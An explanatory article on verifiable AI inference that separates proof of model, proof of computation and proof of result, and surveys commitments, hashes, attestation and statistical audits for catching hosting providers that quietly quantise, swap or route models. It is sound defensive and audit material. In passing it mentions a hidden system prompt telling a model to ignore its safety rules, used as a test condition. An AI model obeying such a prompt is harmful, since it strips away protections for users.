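# Proof of model, proof of computation and proof of result in verifiable AI

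## Three claims about one answer

Verifiable AI is the part of computer science concerned with evidence about what an AI system actually ran. Most people who use a large language model do not run it themselves. The biggest models need expensive hardware, so customers send requests through an application programming interface (API) to a company that hosts the model, and get text back. They cannot tell from the text how the company produced it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, lists what may be happening behind the API: a smaller model under heavy load, weights at lower precision, skipped layers, a shortened context, a cheaper hidden prompt, or an old answer to a similar question.

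A customer who wants more than the company's word may want evidence of which model ran, whether the computation was correct, or whether the answer received is the one the computation produced. Proof of model, proof of computation and proof of result, respectively, are descriptive names for these guarantees. No standard defines these terms, and much of the literature treats two or all three guarantees as one.

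### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a lender pays a hosting company to run a named open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. "Open-weight" means that the developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download. The lender sends a loan file and asks for a recommendation, and the company returns one word, "decline".

The company's software first places the loan file in a prompt template, a fixed frame of text that separates instructions from the user's material and may add instructions the lender never sees. A tokenizer splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The tokens then pass through the network. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the value of a single unit in a network, φ(Σ wᵢaᵢ), where the aᵢ are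 the values of the units that feed into it, the wᵢ are weights set in training, and φ is a fixed non-linear function. One evaluation of the whole network, called a forward pass, produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling rule uses those scores to pick the next token. For longer answers, the software appends that token to the input and repeats the process until it reaches a stopping point.

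The whole run fits in one line:

y = S(F(W, x; c), s)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| W | weights | the 70 billion published numbers |
| x | input | the loan file and the lender's question |
| c | configuration | prompt template, tokenizer, number format, software version, sampling settings |
| F | forward pass | the arithmetic that turns tokens into scores |
| s | sampling seed | the number that fixes the random choices |
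| S | sampler | the rule that turns scores and a seed into a token |
| y | output | "decline" |

The line doesn't show the loop in which each new token depends on the tokens before it. S also uses the sampling settings in c. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) divides a run in much the same way, into continuous arithmetic and discrete choices, because rounding in the arithmetic can vary from machine to machine, while the scores and the randomness exactly determine the choice. Together, W, c and s are the specification of a run. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) also uses "specification" to mean everything that determines how the provider should have produced the output.

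Sampling means that one model, run honestly, can give two different answers to the same loan application. Suppose the network scores "decline" at 2.0, "approve" at 1.5 and "refer" at 0.2. At a temperature of 1 (the temperature setting controls how much randomness enters), these scores correspond to probabilities of about 56, 34 and 9 per cent. Most modern inference engines, according to Karvonen and colleagues, sample with the Gumbel-max trick. The software uses the seed to generate one random number per token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A seed that yields 0.3, 0.4 and −0.2 gives totals of 2.3, 1.9 and 0.0, so the answer is "decline". A seed that yields 0.1, 1.2 and 0.5 gives 2.1, 2.7 and 0.7, so the answer is "approve". Anyone checking the decision therefore needs to know the seed and should ask who chose it.

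The configuration matters about as much as the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a drop in the quality of its coding assistant in spring 2026 to three changes, none of them in the API or the layer that runs the model. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. A caching bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. A new line in the system prompt capped the length of answers, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3 per cent. In the formula, c changed twice and x once, so a check on W alone would have missed all three changes.

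A provider has more reason to quietly change the number format than any other part of c. Seventy billion weights at 16 bits each take up about 140 gigabytes. Quantisation stores them with fewer bits. At four bits, the file shrinks to roughly 35 gigabytes, but a group of weights can have only 16 different values. If those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.1. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that quantisation often also speeds up the model and preserves much of its ability, while slightly changing its output probabilities. In a case where "decline" and "approve" score almost the same, a slight change is enough to reverse the answer.

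### What the lender may want proved

The company is the provider, which runs the model and makes the claim. The verifier is whoever checks the claim, whether that is the lender, an auditor the lender hires, or perhaps later a court.

Proof of model is evidence that the weights W and configuration c used are those identified by a stated reference. The reference might be a short fingerprint of the files the developer published, together with a written list of settings. A product name is too imprecise. As *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) puts it, a cryptographic commitment "binds particular weights, not a marketing name". If the company instead runs an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, proof of model fails, even if the smaller model runs correctly.

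Proof of computation is evidence that the equality in the formula holds, meaning that the output is what the specified procedure yields from given weights, input and settings. Because the weights are taken as given, a company can prove a correct computation with the wrong weights. The proof also has to cover both S and F. Karvonen and colleagues describe a provider that writes whatever text it likes, feeds that text through the right model and hands over the resulting internal values. The values match because a forward pass over that text does produce them, but the model didn't generate the text. In the loan case, the company could type "decline" itself and still pass such a check. Karvonen and colleagues call what the check establishes "reconstructability", as opposed to "generation authenticity".

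Nor does proof of computation have to be a record of what some machine did at some moment. Song's system proves that the provider holds a consistent trace of the computation, whichever processor made it and whenever. Lim and Yong prove a version of the model in simplified arithmetic and say plainly that such a replay is no evidence that an earlier run in ordinary arithmetic took place. (Honest runs can differ slightly from one another too, which makes "what the procedure yields" harder to pin down than it sounds.)

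Proof of result is evidence that the answer or score delivered is the unaltered output of a particular run, for a particular request. Suppose the right model ran correctly on the right file and produced "approve", but a faulty gateway then returned the answer for the next applicant in the queue. Proof of model and proof of computation would both hold for the run, but the lender would still receive the wrong answer. A filter that rewrites outputs, or a cache that serves last week's answer, has the same effect. None of the three proofs shows whether declining this applicant was a good decision.

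### How the literature uses other names

"Verifiable inference" is the most common umbrella term, where inference means using a trained model rather than training it. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for certifying that a returned prediction is exactly what the specified model produces on the declared input. This definition combines proof of model with proof of computation and includes part of proof of result. The survey uses a separate term, "verifiable testing", for evidence that a reported accuracy score comes from the declared model and test data.

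Kind (2025), in *What Does Verifiable Inference Get You?*, divides the subject differently. She describes a run as a model with certain parameters producing an output from an input, and asks for integrity of each of these four parts. Model and parameter integrity fall mostly under proof of model, and input and output integrity are close to proof of result. She does not list the correctness of the arithmetic, which she takes for granted once the right model is in place, so her four requirements would not cover errors from a faulty chip or a buggy sampler.

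"Computational integrity" usually means something near proof of computation, though *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (2025) connects it with trust and provenance among cooperating AI agents. "Provenance" is the least settled of these terms. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines "model provenance integrity" as the binding between the model a service advertises and the system that answers, which is proof of model. In the media industry, "provenance" refers to the history of a file. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes C2PA, an open standard for attaching signed metadata to an image or other file to record who made it, how and from what. This is closer to proof of result, and a C2PA record can be valid even if no one has checked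 the computation that produced the file.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

Nearly every method of proof relies on a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is one word or 140 gigabytes of weights. Changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. If the developer publishes the hash of its weight file, the lender can download the file, compute its hash and compare the two.

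A commitment fixes data in advance and lets its owner reveal it later. According to Balan and colleagues, it must be hiding, meaning that it discloses nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that its owner cannot open it to a different value. A simple construction is Hash(m‖r), the hash of the message m joined to a random string r. Without r, anyone who saw the hash of a loan decision could hash "approve" and "decline" and see which one matched.

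Often a provider wants to commit to a great deal of data and later reveal a small part of it. A Merkle tree makes that cheap. Take four pieces of a weight file, d₁ to d₄, and write H for the hash function:

- h₁ = H(d₁), h₂ = H(d₂), h₃ = H(d₃), h₄ = H(d₄)
- h₁₂ = H(h₁‖h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃‖h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂‖h₃₄)

The provider publishes only the root. To show that d₃ is the third piece, it sends d₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier computes h₃ from d₃, then h₃₄ from h₃ and h₄, then the root, and compares that with the published value. A false d₃ would give a different root. The number of extra hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of pieces, so proving one piece of a file of about a million takes 20. Anchuri and colleagues have the provider build such a tree over all the internal values of a run and then open a few that the verifier picks at random.

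A provider can commit to false data, so a commitment does not show that the data is true. Lim and Yong point out that a set of committed values can be structurally consistent and still contain numbers that no honest run would produce. In their system, only the later proofs of the arithmetic exclude such values.

The holder of a secret key can use it to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the message came from the key's holder and that nobody changed it after signing. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for spreading one model over many machines, combines signatures with Merkle roots, so a machine that alters, omits or reorders the values passing through it would have to forge a signature or a Merkle root. A receipt signed by the company helps the lender in a dispute, because the company cannot later deny having sent it. But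 the receipt is weak evidence of what the company ran. Song calls a signed receipt a statement by the very party whose cheating one wants to detect.

### What a proof promises

In cryptography, a proof is a procedure by which a prover convinces a verifier of an exact statement, such as "this output follows from the committed weights and this input". Balan and colleagues list three properties that a zero-knowledge proof must have.

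Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. Where it fails, a company that did everything right cannot prove that it did. Soundness means that no prover can get a false statement accepted, except with a small, stated probability. If soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, cryptographers call the system an argument rather than a proof, though using "proof" for both is common and harmless here.

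The stated probability matters because systems with the same name differ enormously in it. Song's target is a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance, about one in a trillion, of accepting a response whose share of bad computation exceeds a public threshold. Lim and Yong seal a whole run of a 70-billion-parameter model and then prove a random sample of its pieces. With their measured settings, the sample misses a single false piece among the 161 eligible pieces 158 times in 161. They report this themselves, and they intend the verifier to be able to increase the sample size, which requires more proving.

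A zero-knowledge proof discloses nothing except that the statement is true. Most work on the subject concerns closed models, where the weights are secret. The lender's model is public, but the loan file needs protecting. A zero-knowledge proof could let the lender show an outsider that the named model produced "decline" without revealing the applicant's finances.

### What the verifier has to trust

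Every method requires the lender to rely on something. Cryptographic proofs rely on the mathematical assumption that certain problems are too hard for any computer to solve in practice, so the lender need not trust the company or its machines. However, some proof systems need public parameters that someone must generate honestly. Lim and Yong generated theirs locally for testing, and warn that whoever generates parameters this way may know a secret that breaks the system's security.

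Hardware methods shift trust to the chip maker. Some processors can sign a report on the code and data loaded into a protected area, which is called attestation. According to Song, the lender then depends on the vendor's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing and power use.

Another approach, refereed delegation, requires at least one party to be honest, but the lender doesn't need to know which. The lender gives the same job to two companies. If their answers differ, a referee narrows the disagreement down to one small step and checks only that step. If both companies give the same false answer, the method fails. In a version by Anchuri and colleagues, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size.

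Statistical methods test whether outputs or internal values look like those of honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues collect scores from runs on trusted hardware, set a threshold and flag a provider whose scores lie beyond it. The verdict's reliability depends on that calibration, and some false alarms are expected. The main protocol of Anchuri and colleagues uses cryptography but is also partly statistical, because it relies on the observation that models with very different outputs also differ internally. The evidence that it would catch a provider who forges the internal values in a cleverer way is a series of experiments in which natural attacks failed.

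Finally, the lender can rely on an inspector, such as a regulator to whom the company opens its commitments. The inspector has to be competent and independent, and the company has to show the inspector the same system that customers get. A realistic concern for a lender is "fairwashing", which Anchuri and colleagues mention, where a provider serves a biased model to its users and swaps in an unbiased one for the audit.

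Because the model is open-weight, the lender can also repeat the run on a machine it trusts, which customers of closed models cannot do. Song considers re-execution effective when the verifier has the weights, the full text of the prompt and the seed. The lender can download the weights, but the company would have to disclose its template and seed.

### Bugs, savings and malice

How strong a check has to be depends on what the provider might do. An honest provider may still have bugs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September of that year. One sent requests to servers set up for a different context length; it affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. Another corrupted token generation, so that Thai or Chinese characters occasionally appeared in English answers. The third,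 a compiler fault, sometimes dropped the most probable token. The company's own evaluations did not detect the degradation that users were reporting. Such a provider wants to be checked and hides nothing, so even a modest test, run continuously, is useful.

Guo and colleagues assume a rational company that cheats only where cheating saves or earns money, and does so on at least a tenth of all requests. Random audits work well against such a company. In their example, a test that catches only 1 per cent of bad answers and never flags an honest one still has a 95 per cent chance of exposing the company after about 3,000 audited requests. However, it is hard to tell a provider's intent from the outside. Zhang and colleagues examined 24 endpoints of unofficial resellers of well-known models, and 11 failed a fingerprint test of identity. They add that a mismatch between the claimed and the apparent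 model does not establish what the operator intended. Cai and colleagues also allow for a provider that reroutes requests only to balance its load.

A malicious provider wants a particular outcome and will spend resources to get it. In model training, *Verde* (2025) distinguishes between a lazy server that returns an approximate result to save effort and a malicious one that plants a backdoor. In the loan case, a malicious provider might change one decision about one applicant while serving everyone else faithfully. The audits of Guo and colleagues would not examine that decision, because the auditor checks only the answers to its own queries. *EigenAI* (2026) argues that verifiable inference is most valuable where an output triggers an irreversible action or settles a dispute between parties that distrust each other. In these cases, somebody has a motive to tamper with a single answer.

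A scheme designed for a malicious provider may still not catch every malicious act. Song assumes that the provider has all the weights, keys and user data, and can abandon and retry proofs at will, but explicitly does not aim to catch small changes to the output tokens by a provider that has already run the full computation. Reversing the word "decline" in a written assessment of 300 tokens would reverse the decision while changing only about a third of one per cent of the text.

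## Proof of model: what counts as the same model, and how to tell

Proof of model compares what a provider runs with a reference, so somebody has to decide what counts as a match. Suppose the hosting company rounds the weights of the lender's 70-billion-parameter model to eight bits. The company may call this the same model and the lender may call it a different one, even if they agree on every technical fact. People use at least four criteria of identity:

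- Same bytes: the weight files match bit for bit.
- Same function: both models give the same scores for every possible input.
- Same behaviour within a tolerance: a stated test, on a stated number of answers, finds no difference.
- Same product name: the provider sells both under one name.

Two models with the same bytes compute the same function if their software and settings also match, and two models that compute the same function behave alike. The reverse is not true in either case. The provider chooses the product name, so it is independent of the other criteria.

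### Quantised, fine-tuned and reordered copies

A quantised copy has different bytes and computes a slightly different function. Whether it behaves the same depends on the test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, Cai and colleagues measured 78.17 per cent for Llama 3 70B and 77.84 per cent for a copy in FP8, an 8-bit number format. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit copy scored higher, with 33.21 per cent against the original's 29.55. Someone who uses the model for general questions could reasonably treat the two as the same, but a lender has less reason to, because a slight difference in output could change the decision on a borderline applicant.

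Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. It changes the model's bytes and function, and it can change behaviour on subjects unrelated to the new examples. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 samples of computer code, then had it continue passages from Wikipedia. Their statistical test distinguished the fine-tuned model from the original more than half the time, even after only 42 training steps.

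Reordering the weights has the opposite effect, changing the file and leaving the function alone. Take a tiny network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden units, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)
- output = 2h₁ + 5h₂

For the input (1, 1), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 2 and the output is 16. If we store the two hidden units in the other order and swap the weights 2 and 5 to match, the output is 5 × 2 + 2 × 3, again 16. The two versions agree on every other input too, but their hashes differ. A layer with ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, each with its own hash. On real hardware the last digits of the output may differ between orderings, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Converting the weights to another file format also changes the bytes but not the numbers. A verifier who relies on hashes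 therefore has to fix the format and the order in advance, or an honest provider will fail the check.

### One name for several models, and several names for one

Many providers sell models under an alias, a name that stands for whichever version is current. Gao and colleagues note that the model behind an endpoint (the address to which customers send requests) can change without notice when the provider fine-tunes it or updates the software that serves it. Two people who apply to the lender a week apart may then be assessed by different models under the same name. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a user's bug report that the server in LM Studio, a program for running models locally, ignored the model name in a request whenever only one model was running.

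A provider can also deliberately route requests under one name to several models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training one model on another's answers) would go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic disclosed this, so it is not a deception, but if a customer asked for proof that Fable 5's weights had produced each answer, the answers from Opus 4.8 would fail. A usable reference for such a service has to list both sets of weights and the rule that chooses between them.

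Anthropic's next release did the reverse and gave one model two names. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes them as two configurations of a single model. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. According to the announcement quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 is available only through trusted access programmes, and its safeguards are meant to support work in those same areas.

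Suppose a hospital laboratory with access to Mythos 5.1 receives answers from Fable 5.1 by mistake. If the two products have identical weights, a proof about W alone would pass, even though the laboratory got a product that declines part of the laboratory's work. Proof of model, as used here, also covers the configuration c, which would have to include the safeguards. Anthropic has not published the weights, so outsiders must rely on Anthropic's statement that the two products share them.

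| Case | Same bytes | Same function | Same behaviour within a tolerance | Same product name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | No | No | Often, depending on the test | Usually |
| Fine-tuned copy | No | No | Depends on the training and the prompts | Only if the provider keeps the old name |
| Reordered weights | No | Yes, apart from rounding | Yes | Yes |
| Silently updated alias | No | No | The customer does not know | Yes |
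| Routing service | Varies by request | Varies by request | Varies by request | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Yes, if Anthropic's description is exact | For the underlying model, not for the whole service | Not on tasks where the safeguards differ | No |

For a contract, the most workable definition is probably a list of permitted versions, such as "these weights, at 16 bits or in FP8, with this prompt template". "Same bytes" is easy to check but excludes harmless changes. "Same function" is close to what most customers mean, but nobody can test every input. "Same behaviour" is the only one of the four definitions that a customer can investigate from outside, and it needs an agreed tolerance.

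### What a hash establishes, and who has to vouch for it

The lender can use a published hash to check a weight file it has downloaded, but not to tell which file a hosting company has loaded on its servers. To prove that, the company needs a proof of computation that refers to the same hash, or hardware that measures the weights as it loads them. Cai and colleagues point out that the hardware route also depends on open-source serving software and on some way of distributing or verifying model hashes. The lender needs to get the correct hash from a source other than the hosting company.

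A hash of the weights alone can also be too narrow. In 2025, a developer found that the open-weight model Kimi K2 worked badly on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The model's makers fixed much of the problem by editing a small configuration file that accompanies the weights, and vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* now tells users to take a version of the package saved after a particular date. A reference listing only the hash of the weights would not distinguish the broken package from the repaired one. A better reference covers every file that affects the output, including the tokenizer and the prompt template.

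With closed weights, a provider can instead publish a commitment, which lets it prove later that the model has not changed, but not which model it is. Suppose the company commits to its weights on 1 March, and in June it proves that the committed weights produced the answer about a loan applicant. The lender then knows that the model has not changed since March, but not that it is the one with 70 billion parameters. The company could have committed to a small model on 1 March and given valid proofs for every later answer.

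A hiding commitment mixes in a random string, so a provider that commits twice to the same weights gets two unrelated values. If Anthropic published one commitment for Fable 5.1 and another for Mythos 5.1, an outsider could not tell by comparing them whether the weights were the same. Anthropic would have to prove separately that they were, for example with a zero-knowledge proof.

Mathematics cannot establish that a product name belongs to a particular commitment, so someone has to vouch for the link. If one company develops a model and another hosts it, the developer is the natural choice because its signature is independent of the host. A company that hosts its own model can also sign, but its signature adds no independent evidence. An outside evaluator could provide that evidence by inspecting or testing the weights behind a commitment and signing a statement about them, as long as the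 company then serves the version the evaluator examined.

A registry would put these signed statements in one public place. Each entry would need the product name, the commitment to the weights, a hash of the configuration, its start and end dates, and the signature of whoever vouches for it. The registry's operator must not be able to delete or rewrite old entries, and everyone must see the same list. Otherwise the company could show one commitment to the lender and a different one to a regulator. Public logs of website certificates already work on this principle.

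Such a registry would handle most of the difficult cases in the table. If a provider updated the model behind an alias, it would need a new entry, and a proof that still referred to the old commitment would fail against that entry. A routing service would list several commitments and its routing rule. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would have separate entries with the same weights but different configurations. In 2025, Cai and colleagues wrote that the field still needed standard protocols for verifiable inference, perhaps with lightweight commitments.

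### Comparing two samples of answers

A customer whose provider offers no proof can still study the answers. Because of sampling, one answer is almost worthless as evidence. Gao and colleagues therefore compare two collections of answers, one from the endpoint and one from a reference copy that the auditor trusts. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. It goes as follows:

1. The auditor picks a set of prompts and fixes the sampling settings.
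2. For each prompt, the auditor collects several answers from the reference and several from the endpoint.
3. The auditor measures how similar the answers are within each collection and between the two collections.
4. The auditor works out how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed.
5. If that would happen less often than a limit fixed in advance, usually 5 per cent, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

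Gao and colleagues measure similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is the average similarity within the reference answers, plus the average similarity within the endpoint's answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If both groups come from the same model, the MMD should be close to zero.

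Suppose the reference answers "decline the loan" and "decline the request", while the endpoint answers "approve the loan" and "approve this loan". The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the endpoint's two answers. The four pairs that mix the groups match in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The statistic is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. To see whether 2 is unusual, the auditor can shuffle the four answers into two new groups and repeat the calculation. The two other possible groupings both give −1. The true grouping has the highest value of the three, but chance alone would produce that result a third of the time, so four answers are too few to conclude anything.

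In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens. They drew 250 answers from each side, an average of ten per prompt. The altered versions were quantised copies at several precisions and copies with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. The median power across these versions, meaning the probability that the test detects a difference when there is one, was 77.4 per cent. It was much lower for one version, a 16-bit copy of a 32-bit reference model.

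With the same number of samples, the test also distinguished 13 different models from one another in every trial, except for pairs within the Llama family. It distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 3.1 70B in 75 per cent of trials, so models from the same family are harder to tell apart even when one is almost nine times the size of the other.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies, that offered four Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine, and raised an alarm only if an endpoint differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's failed on every set of prompts, and on the Wikipedia prompts its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. No single audit cost more than a dollar. The endpoints of Together AI all passed,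 although that company had disclosed that it used quantisation. (One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, which the paper declares.)

An endpoint can fail the test without giving worse answers. On automatically marked programming problems, the MMD accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints. Two endpoints can both fail nearly every problem but in different ways, which raises the MMD and leaves their scores equal.

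### Ranking one answer at a time

The MMD test sends the endpoint the same prompt several times, which ordinary customers rarely do. A provider that noticed the repetition could give the auditor special treatment. Zhu and colleagues designed a test that sends each prompt only once and takes its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

For each prompt, the auditor also generates 100 answers on a trusted local copy of the model. The local model then scores these and the endpoint's answer. To score an answer, it finds each token's position in its own list of next tokens, ordered from most to least likely, and averages the logarithms of those positions. If 37 of the 100 local answers score lower than the endpoint's answer, the endpoint's answer has a rank of about 0.37. When both sides run the same model, all ranks are equally likely, so over 100 prompts they should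 spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, measures how uneven they are. When the endpoint runs a different model, the ranks tend to cluster at one end of the range.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to a substitute, from none to all, and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that can't distinguish the models scores about 0.05, its false-alarm rate. For 4-bit copies, the rank test scored 0.39 on Gemma 2 9B, 0.64 on Llama 3.2 3B and 0.59 on Mistral 7B. It beat the MMD test on all three, though only slightly on Llama. On 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, the rank test scored 0.05 and the MMD test scored barely higher, so neither can reliably detect those copies with 100 requests. Both tests easily detected a hidden system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules, which changes the text far more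 than rounding the weights does. The rank test scored 0.86 or above in all six of those cases.

The evidence on 8-bit copies is inconsistent. Gao and colleagues reported good power against them, but when Cai and colleagues ran the MMD test on smaller models, with similar prompts and lengths, power stayed below 20 per cent. Part of the gap may come from how each group estimated the results expected by chance. Cai and colleagues shuffled the answers, while Gao and colleagues mostly drew fresh samples from the reference and warned that shuffling can reduce power. An auditor who wants to detect 8-bit weights should first measure the test's power on the model being audited.

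Other kinds of evidence from text did worse in the same audit study:

- Trained classifiers: Cai and colleagues trained four of them on 10,000 samples from each version of a model. Earlier work had reached about 98 per cent accuracy in telling different models apart with the same set-up, but on quantised copies these scored between 48 and 52 per cent, no better than coin-tossing.
- Asking the model what it is: the answers gave at most a family and a developer. Questions about size or precision got correct answers less than 5 per cent of the time, and a system prompt could usually make a model claim another identity.
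- Exact comparison: with sampling switched off, so that the software always takes the most probable token, one might expect identical text from identical models. Across 100 prompts, the answers from commercial services never all matched those from a local copy.

Some providers also return each token's log probability, the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Cai and colleagues found these values the strongest evidence available from software alone, because they change with small changes in the weights. But they also vary with the graphics processor and the software version, and many providers return only a few of them or none.

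### When only some answers come from a substitute

A provider can save money by substituting a cheaper model on only a fraction of requests. In tests by Cai and colleagues, the MMD method detected substitution fairly well on larger models when every answer came from an 8-bit copy. When only a fifth of the answers came from the copy, it detected the substitution about 5 per cent of the time, the same as its rate of false alarms.

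An auditor could lower the alarm threshold, but would then falsely accuse more providers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, starts from this problem. Honest hosts of the same model choose different temperatures, discourage repetition to different degrees and add default system prompts, usually without documenting these settings. The paper therefore treats an endpoint as honest if any one of 16 to 19 ordinary configurations could explain its answers. Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis.

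Their method requires the weights of the claimed model but only one answer per prompt. The auditor runs the model over each returned answer and computes the surprisal s of every token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. The auditor also computes the surprisal the model would expect at that position, H, and its variance, σ². The score of an answer is:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

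The sums run over the tokens t of the answer. In the earlier loan example, where "decline", "approve" and "refer" had probabilities of about 56, 34 and 9 per cent, a one-word answer of "decline" has a z of about −0.6, "approve" 0.3 and "refer" 2.8. A long answer gets a high score if surprising tokens appear in it much more often than the model would normally produce them.

Next, the auditor finds the single temperature that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero. This corrects for changes that affect the whole batch, such as a host choosing a higher temperature. If a substitute model wrote only some of the answers, a few should still have very high scores, so the auditor counts the answers with a z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many. If the scores followed a normal distribution, 200 honest answers would contain 0.27 of these on average. Mei and colleagues instead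 simulated honest audits under every configuration in their pool and set the limit for the worst one, which gave limits of between 5 and 8 answers.

They required a false-alarm rate of at most 10 per cent on every honest endpoint in at least 16 of 20 repeated calibrations. They tested 26 endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 per cent. When they removed the repetition and presence penalties from the pool, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9 per cent of audits.

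The table gives the power for selected substitutes, with 200 requests unless otherwise noted. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and used a fixed temperature. Long answers had up to 400 tokens and used each host's default settings.

| Claimed model and answer length | Substitute | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 10% replaced, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
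| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The test easily detects models from other families, even at low substitution rates. It is weakest at detecting the previous release of the same model, which is what a customer would get if the provider failed to update an alias. Sending more requests did not help on long answers from the developer's platform. When Mei and colleagues gave the MMD and rank tests the same pool of honest configurations, neither test detected any 10 per cent substitution on short answers with 200 requests. Those tests lose power mainly because the wider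 definition of honesty raises their thresholds.

These results come from a company that tested its own method against its own adaptations of rival methods. Mei and colleagues also simulated the cheating, by mixing real answers collected from the substitutes with answers they generated locally from the claimed model. They could not be certain that the 26 endpoints they treated as honest were honest, because they relied on the hosts' published details and a brief check of whether each host obeyed the temperature setting. Even so, the false-alarm figures are more informative than those from a purely local experiment, because the answers came from independent companies whose settings the auditors did not know.

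Their pool also contains versions with reduced-precision weights, so an FP8 copy counts as the genuine model. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, only 32-bit and 16-bit weights did. An endpoint serving an FP8 copy could therefore pass the first audit and fail the second, even with both working as intended, because they use different criteria for what counts as the same model.

### Auditing models whose weights are secret

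All of these tests need a trusted reference. When the weights are open, the auditor can run the reference model. When they are closed, the best substitute is the developer's own service, or an earlier sample from the same endpoint if the auditor only wants to know whether something has changed. A common alternative is fingerprinting, which compares an endpoint's answers with those of many known models and reports the closest match.

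Zhang and colleagues audited unofficial resellers by fingerprinting their endpoints and comparing prices. One reseller charged the official price for GPT-5, but its endpoint had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Another charged 1.09 times the official rate for GPT-4o mini, but its answers matched a Qwen2.5 model. An endpoint advertised as Gemini 2.0 Flash had the fingerprint of the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and cost about seven times as much. A test of quality alone might not have raised suspicion in that case.

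Fingerprints are good at detecting swaps as large as these but poor at detecting subtle ones. Zhu and colleagues explain that researchers design them to survive fine-tuning and changes in deployment, so that a developer can recognise its model in somebody else's product. An auditor looking for fine-tuning needs a fingerprint that changes when the model is fine-tuned. Mei and colleagues also cite a 2026 preprint which found that a provider can fake a fingerprint.

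### The right weights, wrongly run

Even a perfect statistical test would show only that the answers differ, and a provider can produce different answers with the correct weights. When Zhu and colleagues audited live services, the MMD test flagged Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral 7B every time, while their rank test found nothing unusual. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position. Once they restored the space, the MMD test flagged the endpoint 21 per cent of the time.

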